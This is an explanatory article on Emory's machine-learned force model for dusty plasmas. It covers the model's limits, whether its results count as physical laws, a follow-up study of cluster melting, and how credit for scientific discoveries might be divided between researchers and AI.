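When Emory announced its results in 2025, Nemenman was about to teach students at the Konstanz School of Collective Behavior in Germany how to infer the physics of collective motion in living systems. Individual birds, fish and people are easy to see, but their interactions are less like forces than the interactions between colloids or even cells.

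In 2011, Yael Katz, Iain Couzin and colleagues applied the force picture to golden shiners, a small schooling fish. They tracked the fish and calculated how each one's acceleration depended on the position and velocity of its neighbours. The fish interacted largely by changing speed, and the researchers found no evidence that a fish directly matches its neighbour's orientation. When they compared groups of two and three, they found that pair interactions captured the general pattern. But a fish's response to two neighbours wasn't simply the average of its responses to each one separately, so interactions among three fish also contributed substantially.

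The Emory model adds up forces between pairs, so it could approximate how animals in a group interact but not capture the full rule. One animal's influence on another can depend on where the rest are, partly because animals respond to what they sense. A neighbour can block an animal's view of another, and an animal may pay attention to only a few neighbours at a time.

Unequal influence is less of a problem. Animals often respond to others in front that can't see them, but Emory's pair network can represent interactions that differ in the two directions. *Integrating GNN and Neural ODEs for Estimating Non-Reciprocal Two-Body Interactions* (2024) describes another method for these interactions, designed for groups with more than one type of individual.

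Delays cause a subtler error. Suppose animal A is attracted to animal B with strength k, but responds to where B was a time τ ago. For a short delay, A's acceleration is approximately

k(x_B − x_A) − kτv_B,

where x_A and x_B are the present positions and v_B is B's velocity. A model that uses only the present state could find a second "force" that depends on B's velocity, even though A responds only to position. If the model has no input for v_B, as in Emory's pair network, the effect instead becomes an error in the inferred attraction. At 20 centimetres per second, a fish with a neighbour that reacts after a fifth of a second has already moved 4 centimetres.

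Memory and motivation are harder still to model. A hungry fish may respond differently to the same neighbour than a frightened one, and a fish that is hungry in the morning may not be in the afternoon. A label based on its average behaviour would hide that change. The network could also be given a short history of the motion, but its output would then be harder to interpret as a force.

### From pair forces to a law for bulk plasma

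The Emory team next plans to study larger plasmas. Burton and Nemenman's July 2026 award is for the first phase of the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme to speed up research with AI. Burton told Emory News that they want a tool to analyse plasma at every scale, from 2,000 particles in a laboratory to astrophysical plasma hit by shock waves from supernovas and gamma-ray bursts. The team also includes the astrophysicist Anatoly Spitkovsky of Princeton University and the plasma physicist Ammar Hakim of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory.

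The project is at an early stage. It received one of 278 phase-one awards, which are meant to identify promising approaches and test whether AI can speed up the research. Winners get access to the department's AI models and software.

Nemenman's goal, an equivalent to the ideal gas law, requires a different kind of inference. The ideal gas law, P = nkT, gives a gas's pressure P from its temperature T and the number of molecules per unit volume n, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, but the law doesn't use their positions. It holds for helium and nitrogen at low density, although their molecules exert different forces on each other, so one could know the law without knowing the forces.

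Going from the forces to the law is also difficult. For identical particles in thermal equilibrium with reciprocal pair forces, the pressure is

P = nkT + (2π/3)n² ∫ r³F(r)g(r) dr.

F(r) is the repulsion between two particles a distance r apart, and g(r) describes how often neighbours occur at that distance compared with a random scattering of particles. Emory's method could supply something like F(r), but g(r) depends on how all the particles are arranged at each density and temperature, so it has to come from an experiment, a simulation or a further theory.

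A dusty plasma doesn't satisfy the conditions for that formula. Shu and colleagues, a group that includes Burton and Yu, filmed clusters of 2, 3, 7 and 18 nearly identical spheres. The clusters spent most of their time as slowly rotating crystals, but every few tens of seconds they suddenly melted and the spheres moved like a gas. In simulations, stronger random noise only made the spheres move faster overall, whereas adding non-reciprocal forces produced the sudden melting by transferring energy from the spheres' vertical bobbing to their horizontal motion. A single temperature can't describe a system that switches between two states. Similar switching also occurs in dusty plasmas with hundreds of particles, so adding particles alone may not remove the problem.

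This follow-up cites the machine-learned force but also shows a gap in the earlier model. Vertical motion drives the melting, but Emory's networks infer only horizontal forces.

Researchers could also look for equations that relate average quantities, such as density, flow speed and pressure, without first inferring pair forces. They would not have to track each particle's identity, but they would need different tools. Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues say that ActiveNet can't be used when only averages are available. Emory's model has the same limitation. For large dust clouds, Howe and colleagues propose an average equation of motion based on mean-field theory, which replaces the separate effects of many neighbours with an average one. They say it might also be possible to learn an average Hamiltonian, a function that gives the cloud's energy and determines its motion. An ordinary Hamiltonian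 for the dust alone would not easily account for drag or non-reciprocal forces, because both change the dust's total energy.

In the dusty plasma experiment, the physicists could see every sphere but didn't know the force between them. In an astrophysical plasma of electrons and ions, physicists already know the basic electromagnetic forces but can't follow the individual particles. They don't know how those forces add up over enormous numbers of particles, and they wouldn't learn that from a network that infers the force between two of them.

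## Judging whether a law was found, and by whom

Three of Emory's results could count as the "new physical laws" in the press material: the force function the network learned, the exponent linking a sphere's charge to its mass, and the increase of the fitted screening length with sphere size. Philosophers disagree about what makes something a law of nature, and a few think there are no laws at all. Their tests for lawhood are still useful here because the three results differ in which tests they pass.

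A statement can be true everywhere without being a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* compares the claim that all gold spheres are less than a mile wide with the same claim about uranium spheres. Both are presumably true, but the first is true only because nobody will ever collect that much gold, whereas uranium's critical mass rules out a sphere of that size. Similarly, every sphere in Emory's five runs was less than 14 micrometres wide, but only because the team bought spheres that small.

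Such examples suggest four things to check. A law should hold beyond the cases observed, predict what would happen if conditions changed, have a compact statement, and fit into wider theory.

### Holding beyond the observed cases

The learned force function applies only to one run with 15 particular spheres, because its labels for the spheres have no meaning outside that run. A law can have a limited range, as Galileo's law of free fall applies only on Earth, but the range of this function is far narrower.

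The charge exponent is a claim about spheres in general, although its value varied from 0.30 to 0.80 between runs. Ecologists use a similar rule for islands, S = cAᶻ, where S is the number of species in some group and A is the island's area. If z is 0.3, an island twice as large has 23% more species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) includes this rule among generalizations that have exceptions but still help to explain and predict. Both c and z differ between groups of species and groups of islands, but an ecologist can estimate them from some islands in a group and apply them to the others.

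To use the charge exponent in the same way, physicists would have to measure it in one run and apply it to new spheres under the same conditions. Two of the runs at 1.00 pascal gave the same exponent, which is encouraging.

The evidence for the size-dependent screening length is narrower. Yu and colleagues illustrate the almost threefold variation with a pair of small spheres and a pair of large ones from the 15-particle run. That run also gave the exponent of 0.30, which agrees with the usual charging theory. The screening length can therefore vary strongly even when the charge follows that theory, so the two findings may not share a cause.

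### Predicting what would happen under changed conditions

The philosopher Marc Lange argues that laws would remain true under any change consistent with the laws themselves. "Everyone in the room is sitting" may be true, but it lacks this stability, because it would stop being true if someone shouted "Fire!" James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock have developed a related view, that stability comes in degrees and a generalization can be useful even if it holds under only some changes.

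The learned force function does best on this test. Within the range of motion in its run, it can predict how hard two spheres would push on each other if one were a tenth of a millimetre higher. It can't predict what would happen at another pressure, because pressure isn't one of its inputs.

The exponent does worse because nobody has a rule for how it changes with pressure. Suppose it rises in a straight line from 0.30 at 0.75 pascals to 0.80 at 1.20. The chamber operates between 0.5 and 1.5 pascals. At 0.5, the line gives an exponent of about 0.02, so a 12.8-micrometre sphere would carry only 3% more charge than an 8.00-micrometre one. Above about 1.4 pascals, the exponent would exceed 1. Large spheres would then have more charge for their mass than small ones at the same height, and would float higher. In the experiments, heavier spheres floated lower, so the straight line probably fails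 within the chamber's operating range.

A new sphere size would be a better test than extrapolation. Burton's laboratory also has spheres 10.55 micrometres wide. If one were added to the 9.46-micrometre spheres under the conditions of the 18-particle run, the exponent of 0.80 implies that it would carry 30% more charge than they do at the same height, while the usual theory predicts 12% more.

The fitted screening length may not even be stable when the force stays the same. Take two level spheres with a true screening length of 1.5 millimetres and wakes that each have half the sphere's charge, 0.3 millimetres below it. Matching the screened Coulomb formula to the force at two distances gives these results:

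| Distances used | Fitted screening length |
|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.6 mm | 0.49 mm |
| 0.3 and 1.2 mm | 0.73 mm |
| 0.6 and 1.2 mm | 0.93 mm |

If the formula were right, every row would give 1.5 millimetres. The fitted length in this example depends on the distances chosen, so it isn't a property of the plasma or the spheres. Anyone could repeat the comparison on Emory's learned forces by fitting the near and far distances separately.

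### Stating the result compactly

David Lewis proposed that the laws of nature are the statements in whichever true description of the world best combines simplicity and strength, where strength is how much the description tells us. A list of every fact would be strong but not simple, while "2 + 2 = 4" is simple but tells us almost nothing about the world.

By this standard, the pair network is strong within its run but far from simple, since it has 2,337 adjustable numbers and no formula. The charge result is much simpler, because a single exponent summarizes how charge depends on mass in a run. But researchers have to measure that exponent again for each new set of conditions, which greatly reduces the result's strength.

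Yu and colleagues give no formula for how the screening length depends on size. For each pair of spheres, they chose to use the geometric mean of the two parameters (0.69 millimetres for 0.4 and 1.2). This is a reasonable way to fit the data, but it didn't come from the network.

### The case for calling them laws

Physicists routinely use effective laws, which describe a system without following all its parts. The ideal gas law leaves out individual molecules, Epstein's drag law replaces countless collisions with one coefficient, and the screened Coulomb formula leaves out individual electrons and ions. These laws fail in some conditions. If effective laws count as physical laws, a law for the forces between dust particles can't be ruled out just because those forces result from more basic electromagnetic ones.

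Exceptions don't settle whether a rule is a law either. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright points out that even Newton's law of gravity doesn't give the actual force between two bodies if they are also electrically charged. Two of Emory's largest spheres, a millimetre apart, attract each other gravitationally with about 2 × 10⁻²⁸ newtons, but their electrical repulsion is tens of trillions of times stronger. Cartwright concludes that laws describe what each cause contributes, not what happens overall. Emory's model has this form, since it adds separate contributions from the other spheres, the surroundings and the drag.

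A regularity can also be found before its explanation, as Kepler's laws were. The finding that charge grows faster than diameter could be such a regularity. The earlier measurements in other plasma sheaths make it more credible but less new, and they don't confirm that the effect persists at a single height.

### The case for calling them anomalies

Scientists also find regularities that they don't call laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples that scientists considered "in need of stronger ground", including the tides, the photoelectric effect and the behaviour of Mercury's orbit. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers measured this discrepancy in the nineteenth century. It was important because it contradicted Newton's law of gravity, and Einstein explained it in 1915 with general relativity.

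The charge exponent resembles this case more closely than it resembles Kepler's laws. It contradicts the prediction that charge is proportional to diameter, but it doesn't provide a new rule for predicting the charge in the next experiment, whereas Kepler's third law lets us calculate a newly found planet's orbital period from its distance to the Sun.

Adding "other things being equal" doesn't solve the problem. A metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless someone is hammering on its ends. Lange used this example to show how hard it is to list every exception. If we can't list them, the law may reduce to the claim that the bar expands in proportion except when it doesn't. "Charge grows as a power of mass, with whatever exponent the run has" comes close to being that empty. It does restrict the charges to a smooth curve, but the spheres' masses differ by only about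 a factor of four, and many different curves look alike over so short a range.

The same difficulty affects the theory that Emory's result contradicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey see such a law as a promise that whoever asserts it can name what interfered when it fails. Someone who still holds that charge is proportional to diameter therefore has to name what interfered in the higher-pressure runs, and nobody has done so. If the exponent survives further checks, it gives theorists a specific problem to solve, which is a contribution even if the exponent isn't a law.

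The size-dependent screening is a weaker candidate for a new law. Yu and colleagues say in their conclusion that they "discovered an unexpected dependence" on particle size, but if ion wakes cause it, as they suggest, the dependence mainly shows that the formula is incomplete. The learned force function is closer to an effective law, but its inputs would need to mean the same thing in every run.

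Yu and colleagues describe the ability to go beyond intuition and biased assumptions as "an essential first step" in discovering new scientific laws. The claim in the press material is stronger.

### What the follow-up study used

Laws are valuable partly because other work can build on them. The closest follow-up so far is the February 2026 study by Shu and colleagues, which explains why small clusters of dust particles suddenly melt.

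In a cluster of three, the spheres moved in and out together 7.42 times a second, a motion called the breathing mode. The whole cluster also bobbed up and down 14.57 times a second, about twice as often. A sphere's charge depends on its height, so the bobbing strengthens and weakens the repulsion twice during each breathing cycle. This can amplify the breathing, as a child makes a swing go higher by standing and squatting twice per swing.

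Ion wakes strengthen the effect. When the spheres move closer together, each is drawn more strongly toward the wakes below its neighbours, and the whole cluster gets an extra pull downward. Equal and opposite forces would cancel and couldn't move the cluster's centre. Shu and colleagues represent the process with two linked oscillators:

x₁″ + ω₁²(1 + εx₂)x₁ + γx₁′ = 0

x₂″ + ω₂²x₂ + γx₂′ = a cos(ω₂t) + f₁x₁ + f₂x₁²

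Here x₁ is the breathing and x₂ is the bobbing, ω₁ and ω₂ are their natural frequencies, and γ is the drag. The number ε sets how strongly the bobbing affects the breathing, and a is the strength of a steady outside drive. The terms with f₁ and f₂ come from the non-reciprocal forces. The most important is f₂x₁², because squaring an oscillation doubles its frequency, and twice the breathing frequency is close to the natural frequency of the bobbing. More breathing therefore causes more bobbing, which causes more breathing.

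Without this feedback, the breathing grows at a fixed rate, g₀. With it, the rate is approximately g₀ + CA², where A is the size of the breathing and C is a constant. In the physicists' numerical example, g₀ is 0.525 per second, so the breathing at first takes 1.3 seconds to double. When CA² equals g₀, the doubling time is half as long. If the breathing then doubles in size, CA² becomes four times as large and the doubling time falls to about a quarter of a second. The growth ends when the cluster melts.

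In simulations without wakes, the cluster melted only when the physicists added an unrealistic amount of random noise. Only the simulation with wakes reproduced the weak bobbing at the breathing frequency seen in the experiment. The mechanism doesn't explain everything. Clusters of 18 spheres also melted less violently, but their inner and outer spheres moved in opposite directions and there was no growing downward pull.

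The simulations did not use the learned force. Shu and colleagues gave every pair of spheres the same screening length, 0.45 millimetres, and modelled each wake in the older way, as a positive charge 0.135 millimetres below its sphere. When they compared runs that included wakes with the experiment, each wake had 30% or 40% of its sphere's charge. They cite the PNAS paper for the simulation code and mention that machine learning had extracted how the non-reciprocal force depends on separation.

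This was a sensible choice, because their explanation requires vertical forces and Emory's network infers only horizontal ones. The spheres in each cluster were also nearly identical, so the study could be done without knowing how charge or screening depends on size. The study supports the importance of non-reciprocal forces, which physicists had already measured in other experiments, but it doesn't use or test the two findings that Emory advertised as new physics. Researchers could link the simulation more closely to Emory's result by adjusting the wake's charge and depth until the simulated horizontal force matches the learned one.

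### Who did what

Emory News reported that "expert human physicists are needed" to design the network's structure and to interpret and validate the results. The paper's contributions statement is consistent with this. Yu and Burton did the experiments, all four physicists developed the machine-learning theory, and Yu wrote the code, which Abdelaleem reviewed.

Such statements have no standard place for what a computer contributed. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) proposes adding one to CRediT, a widely used list of research roles. Scientists would record how much AI did at each stage and how independently it worked, without making it an author. A simple version for Emory's work might look like this:

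| Stage | The physicists | The computer |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Chose the spheres, the plasma and the magnet | Located the spheres in the images |
| Equation of motion | Wrote it and assumed that forces act between pairs | No part |
| Inputs and symmetries | Settled them in more than a year of meetings | No part |
| Unknown functions | Chose the measure of error | Adjusted 3,316 numbers to find the functions |
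| Charge and screening | Chose the formula and fixed the mass scale | Fitted the formula to the learned forces |
| Interpretation | Compared the results with theory and proposed wakes as a cause | No part |

Any claim that AI made a discovery rests on the fourth row. No person specified the shape of the force, and none of the four researchers could have drawn it in advance. But the network searched only among functions of the inputs it was given. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) distinguishes between carrying out a search and deciding what to search for, and it warns that talk of autonomous "AI scientists" obscures the difference. In the Emory work, people decided what to search for at every stage.

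### When a discovery belongs to the AI

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that an AI system deserves substantive credit for a discovery if it generated the essential new hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, and produced the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without it. Emory's network meets only the last condition, and even that is debatable.

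Another flexible way to represent functions could replace the network. For example, one could choose six simple curves for each of the pair force's five inputs, then multiply together one curve from each input in every possible combination. That would give 7,776 coefficients to fit, more than three times the number of parameters in the pair network. This method would be clumsier and might need more data, but it would serve the same purpose. Replacing the physicists' choice of inputs would be harder, because a poor choice could leave the pair force mixed up with the force from the trap.

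This matters if credit depends on how hard a contribution is to replace, as *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) argues. In the project it describes, an AI agent did most of the work on a piece of scientific software. The supervising physicist spent much less time but made three decisive interventions, including rejecting a calibration patch and identifying the correct formula. The paper concludes that authorship should stay with the human until agents can question their own approach and defend the answers. Emory's network had much less independence than that agent, since it couldn't change its inputs or reject its own equation of motion.

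Duede and Friedman set a lower standard in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, arguing that a discoverer doesn't need expert competence in the field. They use the example of Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who as a second-year doctoral student noticed odd marks on the chart from a radio telescope. She couldn't explain them, but she kept investigating, and they turned out to come from the first known pulsar. In their view, a discovery either reveals a gap in knowledge, as those marks did, or bridges one by solving a problem that had been intractable. They argue that an AI system can do either without understanding the result, though this wouldn't make it a scientist.

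Under this account, the learned force function is the strongest case for crediting the network with a discovery. The physicists had a well-defined problem, to find the unknown functions in an equation, and the network produced a solution that nobody had been able to write down. The charge exponent is different because it revealed a gap, which appeared only when the physicists fitted a formula and compared the charges with theory. The network was trained only to match forces closely to accelerations, without any expected result for charge that the data could contradict.

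Krenn and Champion (2026) see this kind of limitation as a research problem. They want to turn aims such as curiosity, surprise and understanding into goals a computer can calculate, and they argue that building autonomous scientists is a conceptual challenge as well as a technical one. A version of Emory's system with such a goal might compare each inferred charge with several theories and report the largest conflict. There would then be a stronger case for crediting the system with the second finding too.

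### Nemenman's remark in late 2026

In July 2025, Nemenman said of science as a whole that there were "very few examples" of AI directly finding something fundamentally new. That is now out of date for mathematics, where AI systems have since proved famous conjectures that had been open for decades. Those proofs are discoveries, but proving a conjecture is a different kind of achievement from inferring a force from measurements.

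A proof shows what follows from a set of assumptions, and a computer can check every step. For example, the usual charging theory assumes that electrons and ions reach a small sphere in a certain way. An AI system could prove that, under this assumption, the sphere's charge is proportional to its diameter. The proof would be correct even if the spheres in Emory's chamber behaved differently. The mismatch would mean that the plasma doesn't satisfy the assumptions, which only measurements can test.

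Before Emory's paper, machine learning had helped find new regularities in data, including the faint signal in the laboratory earthquakes and the formula for the density around dark matter, which came from simulated data. The battery-lifetime formula from Xie's group followed in 2026.

People did part of the work in all of these cases, so how many count as discoveries made "directly by an AI system" depends on what "directly" means. Emory's force function and the dark matter and battery formulas count if the program only had to supply a relationship nobody had specified, but none of the cases counts if it also had to choose the question and recognize why the answer mattered.
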